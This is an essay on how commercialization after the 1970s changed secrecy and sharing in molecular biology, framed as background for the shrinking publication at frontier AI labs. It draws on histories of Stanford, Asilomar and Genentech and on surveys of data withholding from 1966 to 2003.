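# Secrecy in molecular biology after commercialization, and the closing of publication at AI labs

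## How molecular biologists shared their work before companies arrived

Molecular biology explains living things through the molecules in their cells, above all DNA, which carries genes. Until the mid-1970s it was largely a university science, and researchers worked more for reputation than for profit. Then biologists learned to move genes from one organism into another and copy them there, and investors saw that bacteria given new genes could make drugs. From the late 1970s, many molecular biologists founded companies, advised them or took their money, and colleagues soon complained that laboratories no longer shared results and materials freely.

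Artificial intelligence has since moved partly in the same direction. Frontier AI labs, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, publish less than they once did. In both fields, this affects people other than researchers, because gene research and AI carry risks that outsiders want to check, and outsiders can check only what they are shown. Biologists have dealt with the problem for some forty years longer, so their record is the natural place to look for evidence. Understanding that record requires some idea of how biologists behaved before the companies came, and even then they were not completely open.

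### Credit for being first

In 1942 the American sociologist Robert Merton described norms that he thought scientists shared. One, which he called communism in a non-political sense, was that scientific findings belong to everyone. Discoverers cannot restrict the use of their findings, but they keep priority, the credit for being first, which scientists normally secure by publishing. In a passage that *For Money or Glory?* (Hong and Walsh, 2008) quotes at length, Merton wrote that a scientist's property in a result comes down to "the recognition by others of the scientist's distinctive part" in it.

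Recognition leads to good posts, well-funded laboratories and prizes. As Hong and Walsh point out, even a scientist who doesn't care about the norm of communism has to publish to get credit.

The same reward also gives scientists a reason to hide their work. Credit goes to whoever finishes first, and a rival with more people may finish first after hearing about a promising half-result, so scientists have reason to keep quiet until the paper is ready. Even after publication, a scientist who withholds a new cell line or technique can get first pick of the discoveries that follow from it. In 1957 Merton listed "secretiveness lest one be forestalled" among the bad habits that an extreme concern with recognition produces. He gave the example of Galileo, who announced an observation of Saturn as an anagram to fix the date of the discovery without telling competitors what it was. Robert Hooke did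 the same with his law of tension.

A later case comes from physics. In the late 1980s Paul Chu submitted two papers on superconductors in which the symbol for ytterbium stood where yttrium belonged. The wrong formula leaked, other groups followed it, and Chu corrected the papers just before they went to print. Chu called it an honest mistake. Others in the field told the story with some sympathy, and said they would have understood had he done it on purpose. (Chu also applied for a patent, so credit may not have been the only thing at stake.)

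In 1974 Ian Mitroff concluded that science has counter-norms as well as norms, and that scientists also follow a rule of secrecy, which constantly conflicts with the rule of openness. Hong and Walsh remark that the theory does not make clear when one rule will prevail over the other. This is a weakness, because the theory then cannot be used to predict whether scientists will share their work or withhold it. It is still useful as a warning, because if the race for credit can produce secrecy by itself, then finding a secretive biologist with a company contract does not show that the contract caused the secrecy.

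### Sharing in the early 1970s

The best-documented example of openness is Stanford University's biochemistry department, which Arthur Kornberg and a group of young colleagues set up in 1959. One of them was Paul Berg, who later shared a Nobel Prize for his work on DNA. Berg told Conger (2015), who wrote a short history of the department for Stanford, that its members shared all their laboratory space. One room might hold people from four research groups, and the students carried news between groups as "a kind of antennae". The professors also pooled their research money, so a new assistant professor could attempt work far beyond what a beginner's own grant could fund. Department members also shared reagents, the purified enzymes and chemicals that took weeks of skilled work to prepare.

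These are fond memories, told decades later in a publication meant to celebrate the department, and Berg himself said that nobody had managed to reproduce the arrangement elsewhere. The department shared more generously than most, but not with everyone equally. In a long interview, *A Stanford Professor's Career in Biochemistry, Science Politics, and the Biotechnology Industry* (Berg, 2000), he called it "quite snooty" towards the rest of the university.

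Molecular biologists at different universities often sent each other tubes of material. Herbert Boyer's laboratory at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) had purified EcoRI, an enzyme that cuts DNA at one particular sequence. In *Wonderful Life*, an interview with Boyer, Gitschier describes this as a time before biologists ordered such enzymes from a catalogue or listed patents or a company on their CVs. Researchers who wanted EcoRI asked Boyer, who gave samples to a laboratory at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research, and to John Morrow, a student of Berg's, among others.

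In 1972 two Stanford biochemists, Janet Mertz and Ronald Davis, found that EcoRI leaves short "sticky" ends, so any two pieces of DNA cut with it will join. The finding would have been valuable to a rival, and the obvious rival was Boyer, who had given them the enzyme. The Stanford group telephoned him. By Berg's account, Boyer arrived within the hour, went through the data, and agreed to work out the sequence of the ends while Stanford described their behaviour. The two papers came out in the same issue of the same journal that November. Sharing worked here partly because both sides could see how each would get credit.

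Scientists also shared unpublished results at meetings. *DNA cloning* (Cohen, 2013), a memoir by the Stanford physician Stanley Cohen, describes a conference in Hawaii that same month. Cohen studied plasmids, small rings of DNA that bacteria carry in addition to their chromosome and that often make them resistant to antibiotics. One evening, Cohen and Boyer told each other about their unpublished results and sketched a joint experiment on napkins. They planned to cut plasmids with EcoRI, let the pieces join in new combinations, and put them into bacteria, which would copy them as they multiplied. The experiment had worked by March 1973. During the project, Boyer learned a still unpublished method for separating DNA fragments while visiting another laboratory, and Cohen's technician Annie Chang, who lived in San Francisco, carried materials between the two universities.

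When word spread that the method also worked on animal genes, scientists began asking Cohen's laboratory for his plasmid, pSC101. The first to receive it was David Hogness, a Stanford biochemist who had been trying without success to clone fruit-fly DNA by another route. Scientists also spread news through preprints, copies of papers sent out before a journal prints them. Around 1980, Berg's department began charging companies for contact with its scientists, and the fee included a quarterly parcel of preprints. The companies got no rights to the discoveries in them, and Berg thought of the fee as a form of tuition.

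The sharing had rules, though, and people broke them or felt that others had. Morrow and Boyer got permission from Donald Brown, who had purified the frog DNA that Morrow had, before they tried to clone it. But according to Yi's *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025), the main history of these years used here, Berg learned of the experiment only after his student Morrow had completed it with Boyer and Cohen. Berg's group lost priority in gene cloning as a result, and he was upset. This happened in 1973, in one of the most open departments in the country, before anyone involved had brought up a patent.

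### From gene splicing to the first firms

Cohen wanted to keep the first cloning result quiet until the paper came out, but Boyer presented it in June 1973 at a Gordon Conference, a specialist research meeting. The audience understood at once that anybody with modest skills could now combine genes from unrelated organisms, and some of them worried about what a bacterium with a cancer virus's genes might do if it escaped. The next morning they voted to send a letter alerting the National Academy of Sciences, and the two chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, published it in *Science*.

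An earlier alarm had also started because somebody talked freely about unpublished research. In 1971 Mertz told a summer course about her plan to put genes from a tumour virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. An instructor, Robert Pollack, rang Berg to object, and Berg shelved the work. If Boyer had kept to Cohen's wish, the debate would probably have waited until the journal printed the paper in November. Cohen's caution was not commercial, since Stanford's licensing office first telephoned him about a patent in May 1974.

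The Academy turned to Berg, and in July 1974 he and ten other scientists, including Boyer and Cohen, published a letter asking researchers everywhere to stop two kinds of experiment until they understood the dangers: giving bacteria a type of antibiotic resistance they did not already have, and joining animal-virus genes to plasmids. Nobody could enforce the pause, but Berg and Singer (1995) report in *The recombinant DNA controversy* that researchers observed it universally.

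In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to decide whether to lift the moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* reports that 16 journalists attended, along with lawyers. The participants agreed, despite some loud dissent, that work should resume under strict rules.

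The public could watch scientists at Asilomar argue about the safety of their own work, which was new, but some subjects were not discussed openly. At the opening session David Baltimore, one of the organisers, ruled out military uses and the genetic engineering of humans. The organisers also considered inviting Ethan Signer, a biologist who wanted to discuss who would control the technology, but did not. Stanford had applied for a patent on the cloning method in November 1974, three months before the meeting, and few of those present knew. Berg did know, and Yi cites evidence that he feared publicity would derail the safety talks. When Robert Helling, a co-author of the first cloning paper, asked Cohen about the application at the meeting, Cohen would not discuss it.

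The NIH issued its guidelines in July 1976. They graded experiments by risk, matched each grade to a level of containment, from ordinary good practice up to airlocks and exit showers, and required weakened bacteria for some of the work. The Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) advised the NIH on the rules, largely in public. The NIH could punish a breach by withholding grants, which gave it strong leverage over universities but none over privately funded laboratories, as critics pointed out at a public hearing that June. How the guidelines should treat company secrets became a separate dispute.

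In April 1976 Boyer and a young venture capitalist, Robert Swanson, founded Genentech. For a while the company did its research in Boyer's university laboratory. Berg defended Boyer's right to go into business but thought it "totally inappropriate" to do this work there. Genentech soon had rivals. Cetus, a Berkeley company that already sold biological know-how, took up gene splicing with Cohen as an adviser, and Walter Gilbert of Harvard pursued the human insulin gene with Biogen. Genentech succeeded first, in 1978, by building the gene chemically instead of taking it from human cells, which also avoided the strictest containment rules. The drug maker Eli Lilly signed a contract with Genentech, and US regulators approved the insulin for patients in 1982.

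Patent law also changed in 1980. A patent gives its owner a temporary right to exclude others from an invention in return for publishing how it works. That year the Supreme Court allowed patents on engineered organisms, and the Bayh-Dole Act made it easier for universities to own and license what they invented with federal money. The Cohen–Boyer patent was also granted that year. It and its successors earned the two universities more than $100 million, according to NHGRI, the US government's genome research institute. Cohen recalled that his first reaction to the idea of a patent was "quite negative". He doubted that anyone should patent basic research the public had paid for, and wondered whether a patent would slow the science down. The licensing office persuaded him that only companies would ever pay for a license. Berg resisted consulting for longer because he feared losing credibility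 in the safety debate, but in 1980 he co-founded a company, DNAX.

### What scientists withhold, and from whom

People who complain of "secrecy" in science may mean quite different acts. Withholding is any refusal or delay in sharing results, data or materials, and it helps to specify which kind each time.

In the spring of 1973, Cohen wanted silence before publication, in which a scientist declines to discuss work that is still under way or a paper that is still with the journal. This is the mildest kind of secrecy, since it ends when the paper comes out. In a publication delay, the scientist holds back a finished result, perhaps until a lawyer has filed a patent application. The main surveys of the subject count only delays of more than six months.

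A scientist may also publish promptly but refuse to send the research materials that others need to repeat or extend the work, such as a cell line, a plasmid or an engineered mouse. One motive is rivalry. Another is that growing and packing samples for strangers is slow, tedious work that earns little credit. Omitted details are harder to spot than a refusal. A published paper may leave out a step, or include one that depends on a skill that only people trained in that laboratory have.

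Trade secrets restrict the sharing of knowledge most. A trade secret is commercially valuable information protected only as long as its owner keeps it secret, so the owner has no reason ever to publish it. Patents have the opposite effect, because anyone may read how a patented method works, even if using it requires a licence. Both serve commerce, and critics of commercial science tend to mention them together.

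Three audiences for research matter in the rest of this history: fellow scientists, regulators and the public. One may know what another does not, as in an episode at UCSF that Yi reconstructs. Early in 1977 Axel Ullrich, a young researcher in Howard Goodman's laboratory, was racing to clone the rat insulin gene. He used a plasmid called pBR322, which he had obtained from Boyer's laboratory through the usual friendly exchange. He thought the NIH had cleared it, but the NIH had approved the plasmid without yet certifying it, and the guidelines required both. The laboratory discovered the breach on 4 February, kept working with the clones into March, and later destroyed them.

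For a time, colleagues knew about an experiment that the official oversight system had not examined. The university's administration looked into it only after rumours had spread, and a reporter soon telephoned Boyer. *Science* made the story public that September. By then it had also published the group's insulin paper, which named a different, certified plasmid, and some suspected that the experiment had not gone quite as described. In the drug industry, by contrast, companies routinely give regulators files that competitors may not read.

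## Two explanations of the new secrecy: commercial ties and rivalry for credit

Most of the early complaints came from insiders, and the first quarrel was over Stanford's patent on gene cloning. While preparing the application, the university's attorney, Bertram Rowland, asked the scientists who had written papers with Cohen and Boyer to sign statements that they were not inventors. Yi recounts that John Morrow and Robert Helling refused. In January 1975 Morrow asked Cohen and Boyer how they could patent methods that the NIH had mostly paid for, and insisted that others must be able to do research "without restraint by your patent". Helling thought that even the narrowest list of inventors had to include six people. Cohen replied that the university had started the patenting and that he would not personally gain from it.

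These letters were about ownership and credit more than secrecy, but the suspicion spread. At a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) symposium in June 1976, some scientists accused Cohen of trying to control cloning research through the patent. The following year David Martin, a microbiologist at UCSF, complained in *Science* that "capitalism sticking its nose into the lab has tainted interpersonal relations".

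In August 1979 *Newsweek* quoted Paul Berg as saying that ideas no longer flowed freely and that people at scientific meetings whispered to each other about their companies' products as if they belonged to a secret society. Donald Kennedy, a biologist and the president of Stanford, said in a speech at the University of Pennsylvania in December 1980 that scientists who used to share unpublished results and cell lines without hesitation had become much more reluctant to do so. Wright and Wallace (2016), in *Varieties of Secrets and Secret Varieties*, cite both men in tracing how an academic field with strong norms of openness became a secretive one with corporate connections.

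These are impressions, and Berg had spent twenty years in an unusually generous department, so the contrast may have looked sharper to him than to others. But neither man was hostile to business. Berg co-founded a company the next year, and Kennedy's university owned half of the cloning patent.

### The case against commerce

Sheldon Krimsky of Tufts University, who sat on the RAC, told *Nature* in January 1980 that he was "very concerned about the growing influence of industry on academic science". *The Biology Business*, an essay written soon afterwards by a Canadian biologist, quotes the interview at length. Krimsky worried mainly that companies would steer research away from subjects the public needed, such as nutrition and the environment. He compared this danger to the effect of military money on an earlier generation of scientists. Secrecy was one of several symptoms of industry's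 influence, a subject Krimsky was still pursuing two decades later, when he wrote about it for lawyers in *The Profit of Scientific Discovery and Its Normative Implications* (Krimsky 1999).

The social scientist Martin Kenney made the argument most fully in *Biotechnology: The University-Industrial Complex* (1986). Findings that used to earn only recognition could now become products, so a professor who owned shares had reason to treat the laboratory as a source of property. Students and junior researchers had reason to wonder whether they were apprentices or cheap staff for the professor's company.

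The historian Susan Wright made a broader claim in *Molecular Politics* (1994), which describes a "cloning gold rush" between 1979 and 1982 followed by the growth of a new commercial ethos. If biologists in general came to think of results as things they might sell, even those with no ties to investors would start to guard their work. Wright's version of the argument is therefore stronger but also much harder to test, because it leaves few unaffected biologists to serve as a comparison.

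All these critics assumed that openness had made the field productive. Science for the People's *Perspectives on Biotechnology*, an opinion piece from an organisation of radical scientists, called the free exchange of materials and information a cornerstone of American biomedical research and pointed out that the public had paid for nearly all the knowledge behind the new companies.

### How a company's interest slows a paper

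An invention generally cannot be patented once it is public, and a talk or paper can be enough to make it public. American law gave inventors a year after first publication to file an application, while most other countries gave them no time at all. Cohen and Boyer published in November 1973 and, according to a cover story in *Time* in March 1981, signed their application a week before the American deadline. By then they had lost the chance of patents abroad. Anyone who also wanted foreign patents had to see a lawyer before making the work public.

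The lawyer needs a written account of the invention, a search of what others have published, and a set of claims. Broad claims need broad evidence, so the lawyer may also want the experiment repeated in another organism before filing, and meanwhile the scientist has to keep quiet. After filing, the scientist can talk. A patent alone should therefore cause a delay of weeks or months that then ends. (The patent document was no substitute for early news. The US patent office at that time kept applications confidential until it granted them, which in the Cohen–Boyer case took six years.)

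Corporate sponsors can also restrict publication. In 1981 the German chemical company Hoechst agreed to pay Massachusetts General Hospital about $70 million over ten years for a department of molecular biology. In return it got an early look at manuscripts and first call on licences. Such terms became common. The economists Jerry and Marie Thursby, who surveyed companies that license university inventions, reported in 2003 that just over a quarter of the agreements let the company delete information from a paper before submission, and more than two-fifths let it delay publication, by an average of nearly four months. These figures describe what the agreements allowed, and companies may not always have used these rights.

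In an invented but ordinary case, a postdoctoral researcher with a company grant gets a cell line to make large amounts of a useful protein in March. Without the grant, the head of the laboratory might telephone a friend at another university that week and describe the result at a conference in June. But the contract requires the laboratory to report to the company first. The company takes thirty days to read the draft paper, then asks for sixty more so that its lawyers can file for a patent. The lawyers also want one more experiment. The laboratory submits the paper to a journal in September, and it appears in January without the recipe for the nutrient broth, which the company already uses in production and has asked the laboratory to leave out.

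A reader in January sees a normal paper, with no sign that the result is ten months old. Counted from April, when the draft was ready, the delay falls just under the six-month minimum that the main surveys use. The missing recipe is more serious, because the paper will never contain it. Readers who try to repeat the work may fail and blame their own technique.

In Boyer's day, a friendly letter was often enough to get cells from another lab. Now the university sends back a material transfer agreement, a contract that accompanies the sample. It may forbid the recipient to pass the cells on, or give the provider a claim on whatever the recipient makes with them. Some agreements also require recipients to show the provider their manuscripts. Lawyers at the recipient's university may object to the claim on future inventions. Although neither scientist has refused anything, the researcher who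 wanted the cells has to wait while the two universities negotiate, or gives up and does something else.

Universities had come to want these contracts. Genentech and the drug maker Hoffmann-La Roche were developing a type of interferon, a virus-fighting protein then famous as a possible cancer drug. Around 1980 it emerged that cells from the University of California had contributed to it. *The Biology Business* suggests that the gene may have reached the company through biologists' old habit of swapping strains. The university sued both firms. It had already won $350,000 and future royalties from Genentech over work on human growth hormone that one of its researchers had taken with him to a job there.

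Scientists could draw a similar lesson from César Milstein's experience in Britain. Milstein, who helped invent the method for making pure antibodies in bulk, applied for no patent and gave away cells and procedures. An American institute and two of its employees then obtained patent rights in the same field. After a few such cases, even a scientist with no ties to a company might reasonably ask for a signature before sending out samples.

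Consulting also discourages open conversation. *Time* reported that by 1981 companies were paying part-time consultants $1,000 a day or more. Consultants normally promise not to reveal what the company is doing. When one is asked an interesting question at a meeting, he or she must work out whether the answer came from the university laboratory or the company's, and it is easier to say nothing. Colleagues who know about the arrangement also have reason to keep quiet, because whatever they mention may reach a rival firm. Some students charged that their supervisors ran research meetings to collect ideas for a company. If so, a single consulting contract might make many people who had signed nothing reluctant to talk.

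Trade secrets mostly concern production, such as the strain, the growth conditions and the steps to purify the product. A company can sell a drug for decades without disclosing them, and competitors who buy the drug still can't see how it was made. Managers also have reasons to time their announcements. Yih (1980), in *Recombinant DNA*, describes how Biogen announced in January 1980 that its scientists had made interferon in bacteria, going to the press almost as soon as they had presented the work at MIT. The shares of its two big backers rose the next day.

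Genentech's scientists reported yields more than 50,000 times higher than Biogen's, yet Biogen got more attention. An investment firm's explanation was that Schering-Plough, one of Biogen's backers, needed good news because it was about to lose patent protection for an antibiotic that brought in at least 40% of its earnings. Companies with better prospects, the firm thought, would be imprudent to describe early success in the laboratory. Here commercial interests led one company to publicize its work prematurely and gave the others a reason to keep quiet.

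Industry funding was also too small to change a whole profession directly. By Hong and Walsh's figures, industry's share of American university research funding rose over three decades from under 3% to a peak of just over 7%, then fell back. The share was surely larger in the parts of biology that companies cared about. Patents grew much faster, from 434 granted to American universities in 1983 to 3,259 in 2003. Anyone who blames commerce for a general rise in secrecy therefore has to point to patents, consulting, equity and the spread of a commercial outlook more than to grants.

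### Rivalry before there were companies

The American sociologist Warren Hagstrom explained much of the same behaviour before molecular biology was commercialized. In *The Scientific Community* (1965), Hagstrom treated a scientific paper as a kind of gift, for which colleagues give recognition in return. Scientists who fear that others will publish first hide unfinished work, rush into print, or move to a problem with fewer competitors. The pressure should be worst where many capable people agree on which problem matters most. Hagstrom measured this fear in a 1966 survey.

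In 1951 Linus Pauling, the leading structural chemist of the time, wrote to Maurice Wilkins at King's College London to ask for copies of his X-ray pictures of DNA. Wilkins put him off. James Watson and Francis Crick, in Cambridge, later drew on measurements that Rosalind Franklin had made at King's. Some of these reached them without her knowledge, though historians disagree about how much she knew. After Watson and Crick worked out the double helix in March 1953, Watson wrote to Max Delbrück, a friend at Pauling's institute, and asked him not to tell Pauling. Delbrück disliked secrets and told Pauling at once.

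Nobody in this story had a company or applied for a patent, yet there was a refusal to share data and an attempt to keep a finished result from the person who would most have liked to see it. The secrecy ended quickly, because Watson and Crick published in April to secure the credit. Rivalry for credit may explain why scientists keep quiet for weeks or months before a paper, but it is a weaker explanation for a recipe that is never published.

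Older cases also suggest that scholars can be secretive without a commercial motive. Descartes asked a correspondent to tell Thomas Hobbes as little as possible about his unpublished opinions, because he suspected that Hobbes wanted to build a reputation at his expense. In the twentieth century, the scholars who held the Dead Sea Scrolls from one of the caves near Qumran kept other researchers away from the originals and tried to stop anyone else from publishing the texts. According to Hong and Walsh, they wanted to keep writing papers from the material and to make it harder for critics to check their theories. A biologist who keeps a new mouse to make further discoveries with it may be doing much the same.

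Some refusals are not strategic. A laboratory that publishes a paper on a popular mouse may receive dozens of requests for it, and someone has to breed the animals, check that they still carry the right gene, and ship them alive. Hong and Walsh observe that this work can easily bring less reward than spending the same hours on a new discovery. If so, refusals will increase whenever requests do, even if scientists are as generous as before.

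Anyone who attributes the secrecy to rivalry for credit still has to explain why it got worse around 1980. One answer is that the number of scientists grew faster than the number of good posts and famous prizes, so more people competed for each one. Gene cloning probably mattered too. A biochemist in the 1960s might spend years learning to purify one enzyme and have almost no competitors. After 1973 any competent laboratory could pursue any gene with roughly the same tools, and several often pursued the same one. Cloning also gave laboratories stocks of plasmids and cell lines that others wanted. On this account, cloning would have made biologists more secretive even if it had not attracted investors.

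The race for the insulin gene shows how hard it is to separate the two causes. Janet Hopson, a writer who spent 95 days observing Boyer's laboratory at UCSF, found the young scientists intensely competitive, and thought "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules". Genentech was paying for insulin work in the same laboratory, and its founding strained Boyer's close collaboration with Goodman, who was now a competitor. The young researchers were probably guarded both because of the company and because the first person to clone insulin would be famous, and they may not have known which reason mattered more to them.

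The desires for money and for credit can also go together. The historian Nicolas Rasmussen, whom Yi quotes, saw Genentech's triumph as a sign that commercial interests were entering science's own system of credit. A patent that names its inventors also publicly credits them with the discovery, which was much of what had upset Morrow and Helling.

### Patents and companies as a help to openness

Some economists and historians think patents reduce secrecy, contrary to what critics of commerce argue, because a scientist who relies on a patent instead of a trade secret no longer needs to keep the work secret after filing the application.

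In *Contracting Over the Disclosure of Scientific Knowledge*, Gans, Murray and Stern (2013) built a mathematical model in which a company and a scientist bargain over how to disclose results that have both commercial and scientific value. They can keep the results secret, patent them, publish them, or both patent and publish. The scientist wants to publish, and the company fears helping competitors. The company has less to fear from a paper if the patent already reveals most of the same information, or if the patent is strong enough to keep imitators out. The model therefore predicts that stronger patent protection makes companies more open, and that companies whose scientists care more about publishing will patent more.

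Companies that let their scientists publish can stay in touch with university research more easily, because their scientists take part in it. They can also hire better scientists, or the same ones for less pay. Scott Stern, one of the model's three builders, had earlier compared job offers that young biologists received at about the same time. Companies that let them take part in open science tended to offer lower pay, so scientists were giving up salary for the chance to publish.

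Open science is most common among companies in industries such as pharmaceuticals, where patents are strong. By the reasoning above alone, companies with weak patents should be the keenest to publish, because they have less to lose and benefit just as much from the lower salaries. Gans and colleagues take the actual pattern as a sign that patents make the bargain possible.

Genentech fits the pattern. Boyer insisted from early on that its scientists should publish, because he thought good researchers would not join otherwise. His business partner, Swanson, had doubts at first. The company's lawyers filed for patents before the papers came out. Its first big result, making the human hormone somatostatin in bacteria, appeared in *Science* in December 1977 like any university paper.

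Steven Shapin, a historian of science, argued more broadly in *The Scientific Life* (2008) that the picture of industry as naturally secretive came largely from academic sociologists, most of whom had little experience of industrial laboratories. Research managers had known for decades that they could not keep good scientists without letting them publish and choose some of their own problems. Some people who moved to biotechnology companies found them freer and more collegial than the universities they had left, where each professor ran a small separate enterprise and spent much of the time begging for grants.

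The model gives critics of secrecy little support where patents are hard to enforce. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a competitor's factory uses a patented way of growing cells, for example, so the owner of such a method is better off keeping it secret. A patent can also let people read about a result while discouraging them from building on it. In the longer version of the model by Gans and colleagues, later scientists may avoid open follow-up work so that they don't have to pay for licences.

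The most important limit is that a patent's effect depends on what the scientist would have done without it. A company scientist who could not patent might never have been allowed to publish, so a patent makes publication possible, whereas a university scientist would have published anyway, so a patent adds a delay and perhaps a licence fee. Patents can therefore open up industrial research while slowing academic research. Much of the disagreement between Shapin's side and Krimsky's comes from looking at different groups of scientists.

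Individual scientists combine these methods. *How to Share "A Really Good Secret"* (2015) draws on 46 interviews and 58 oral histories with researchers in biotechnology and digital audio, and sorts their tactics into sharing with people they trust, withholding selected parts, delaying, and patenting. It treats both patenting and withholding as ways of managing to share. A scientist who withholds one crucial detail, for example, may feel free to discuss everything else.

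### What each explanation predicts

Both sides of this dispute expect scientists to have been more secretive in 2000 than in 1970. University patents, industry money and the number of researchers competing for the same posts all grew in those years, so a rise in secrecy fits either explanation. A useful test has to look at who withholds, what they withhold, and in which fields.

If commercial ties caused the new secrecy, scientists with industry ties should withhold more than similar colleagues without them, and the type of tie should matter. Patents should delay publication briefly, until the application is filed. Company grants with review clauses should cause longer delays and some deletions. Consultants and shareholders should become guarded in conversation, and trade secrets should leave gaps in published methods. Secrecy should have grown more in biology than in mathematics or most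 of physics, and earlier among biologists working on insulin or interferon than among those studying how fruit flies develop. Removing a commercial restriction should also restore sharing, so more scientists should work with a mouse or gene after a company gives up its claims on it.

If, as Wright argues, a commercial outlook spread through the whole field, scientists with no commercial ties would have become secretive too. Comparing scientists with and without contracts would then understate the harm from commerce. Only comparisons between fields or periods could detect the field-wide effect.

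If rivalry for credit is the main cause, the scientists who worry most about being beaten should be the most secretive, whoever pays them. Secrecy should be worst where many groups compete for the same recognized goal, and should have been common there before 1975. It should mostly cover unfinished work and end with publication, except for research materials that could lead to further discoveries. Laboratories that receive the most requests should refuse the most. Secrecy should also occur in fields with almost nothing to sell, such as mathematics.

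The economists' argument about patents leads to different predictions from the other two. If it is right, academics who patent should be no more secretive than their colleagues once they have filed their applications. Companies should publish more where patents are strong, and trade secrecy should grow where courts or legislators weaken patents.

A scientist can have a company contract and also fear rivals, and the two may reinforce each other, since a discovery worth millions attracts more competitors. A study that records only the contract will attribute to it some of the secrecy caused by rivalry. Companies also tend to approach scientists at the front of crowded fields, who had reason to be secretive before they received any company money.

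## What surveys found about withholding, 1966 to 2013

Berg and Kennedy were comparing the laboratories of 1980 with the ones they remembered. Checking such memories requires a question that scientists were asked both before and after the companies came, and there seems to be only one. In 1966 Hagstrom, the sociologist who thought of papers as gifts, mailed a questionnaire to scientists at American universities with graduate programmes. He asked whether they would feel quite safe discussing their current research with people doing similar work at other institutions. He got 1,947 replies, a response rate of 89% that none of the later faculty surveys came near. In 1998 John Walsh and colleagues asked a new sample almost the same question, and Hong and Walsh later compared the answers in the three fields that the samples shared.

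The table gives the share of scientists who did not feel safe talking to everyone and the share who were at least slightly worried that someone else would publish first.

| Field | Guarded, 1966 | Guarded, 1998 | Worried about rivals, 1966 | Worried about rivals, 1998 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experimental biology | 55% | 87% | 63% | 81% |
| Mathematics | 45% | 55% | 60% | 68% |
| Physics | 48% | 64% | 68% | 67% |
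| All three | 49% | 72% | 64% | 74% |

Only 89 biologists answered the question about safety in 1998, so their figure could be off by about seven points either way, but the rise is still far too big to be due to chance. The mathematicians' rise is based on only 42 people in 1998 and may be due to chance. The 1998 total is slightly exaggerated because biologists' share of the answers grew from 30% in 1966 to 46% in 1998. With the 1966 mix of fields, it would be about 69%.

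The 87% also makes biologists sound more secretive than they were, since it includes anyone who would talk to everyone except one rival. The average scores that Hong and Walsh report imply that about 13% of the biologists felt safe with everybody, about 71% felt safe with most people, and about 16% did not feel safe. Most of them therefore still talked about unfinished work but chose whom to tell.

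I would worry more about whether the two groups of biologists were alike.

Hagstrom drew his biologists from university departments, while Walsh's came from the membership lists of societies for biochemistry, molecular biology and cell biology, and may have included more people from crowded fields. The 1998 question was also worded slightly differently. It no longer mentioned other institutions, and it told scientists to exclude their collaborators, which may have made them think of rivals. Walsh's group received 399 replies, about half of those it sought, and Hong and Walsh could use only 202 after excluding sociologists and people who worked in industry. When they replaced Hagstrom's biologists with 387 biomedical researchers whom Daniel Sullivan had surveyed in 1968, the result hardly changed.

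Surveys from only two dates can't show when the change happened, and some of it may have come before Genentech. Physicists also became more guarded without becoming any more worried about rivals, so fear of being beaten to a result cannot fully explain the change in every field.

Both surveys covered the mildest kind of withholding, silence about unfinished work. Nobody in 1966 asked scientists how often a colleague had refused them a cell line or a plasmid. The closest thing to an early baseline is Katherine McCain's study of geneticists in the 1980s, which Hong and Walsh cite. She found that they mostly shared research tools easily but warned that formal property rights were starting to strain the custom. By then the first companies were several years old. The belief that scientists shared materials more freely before 1976 therefore depends on recollections such as Berg's and Boyer's.

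### Delays and refusals in the 1990s

David Blumenthal, a health-policy researcher at Harvard, led the first large surveys of the new ties between universities and companies. In 1986 his group published one survey of biotechnology firms and another of more than 1,200 university scientists. Biotechnology researchers with industry funding were much more likely than those without it to report that their work had led to trade secrets. The surveys mainly covered industry support, so they are little help in judging how often academics refused one another's requests.

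In 1997 Blumenthal and colleagues published answers from 2,167 life scientists to more direct questions. In the previous three years, 19.8% had delayed publishing a result by more than six months at least once, and about 9% had refused to share results or materials with another university scientist. Scientists who delayed cited patents most often and priority nearly as often. Those who refused cited priority most often, followed by the cost or scarcity of the material. The group concluded that withholding was not widespread.

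That is a fair reading of the numbers, which count scientists rather than papers. A scientist who held up one paper out of ten counts as much as one who held up all ten. Biomedical researchers in a later survey published about seven papers in two years, or roughly ten in three years. At that rate, if each scientist who reported a delay in the 1997 survey had held up a single paper, only about 2% of papers would have been late.

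But even a few delays can matter if they hide important results. According to press coverage of the 1997 survey, cited in Krimsky's (2018) slides on secrecy in science, 28% of the roughly 410 scientists who had delayed publication did so partly to hold back results they did not want. That is between 5% and 6% of all respondents. Patent applications and competition with other laboratories do not explain these delays, which could equally protect a sponsor's drug or a professor's theory.

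Counts of publication delays leave out results that are never published. *Real Impediments to Academic Biomedical Research* (Cohen and Walsh, 2008) reports that in a 2004 survey, 7% of academic biomedical researchers acknowledged delaying publication by more than a month in the past two years to protect the commercial value of a finding, and 4% had decided not to publish one. These figures can't be compared with the 19.8% from 1997, which covered longer delays for any reason over a longer period.

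### One in ten requests, or half of all geneticists

In 2000 Eric Campbell, who had worked on the 1997 survey, and colleagues mailed a questionnaire to 3,000 scientists at the 100 universities with the most NIH money. About 64% of those eligible replied (1,849 people), and two-thirds of them were geneticists. *Data-Sharing and Data-Withholding in the Genetics and the Life Sciences* (Campbell and Bendavid, 2003) summarizes the geneticists' answers about requests concerning published work. Of those who had asked another academic for information, data or materials, 47% had been refused at least once in the previous three years. But only 10% of requests had failed, and only 12% of geneticists said they had refused anyone.

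The first two figures can both be true. If each request independently has a one-in-ten chance of refusal, a scientist who makes six requests has a 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53 chance of getting everything. The chance of at least one refusal is about 0.47, which matches the share that Campbell's group found.

However, the geneticists had made about nine requests each on average, according to HealthDay's *Selfish Science* (2002), a news report on the survey. If each request had a 10% chance of refusal, about 61% of geneticists should have been refused at least once (1 − 0.9⁹ ≈ 0.61). Fewer were, probably in part because a few people made far more requests than the rest. If three-quarters of geneticists made three requests each and a quarter made 27, the average would still be nine, but 27% of the first group and 94% of the second should be refused at least once, or 44% overall. Refusals probably also cluster.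 Someone who needs a closely guarded mouse may ask several times and be refused each time, while someone in a quiet field is never refused.

Geneticists made an average of nine requests each over three years, and a tenth were refused. That is 0.9 refusals per geneticist, or about two for each of the 47% who had any. It is accurate to report either that about half of geneticists were refused or that about one request in ten was, but the second figure better describes what a scientist could expect when writing to a colleague.

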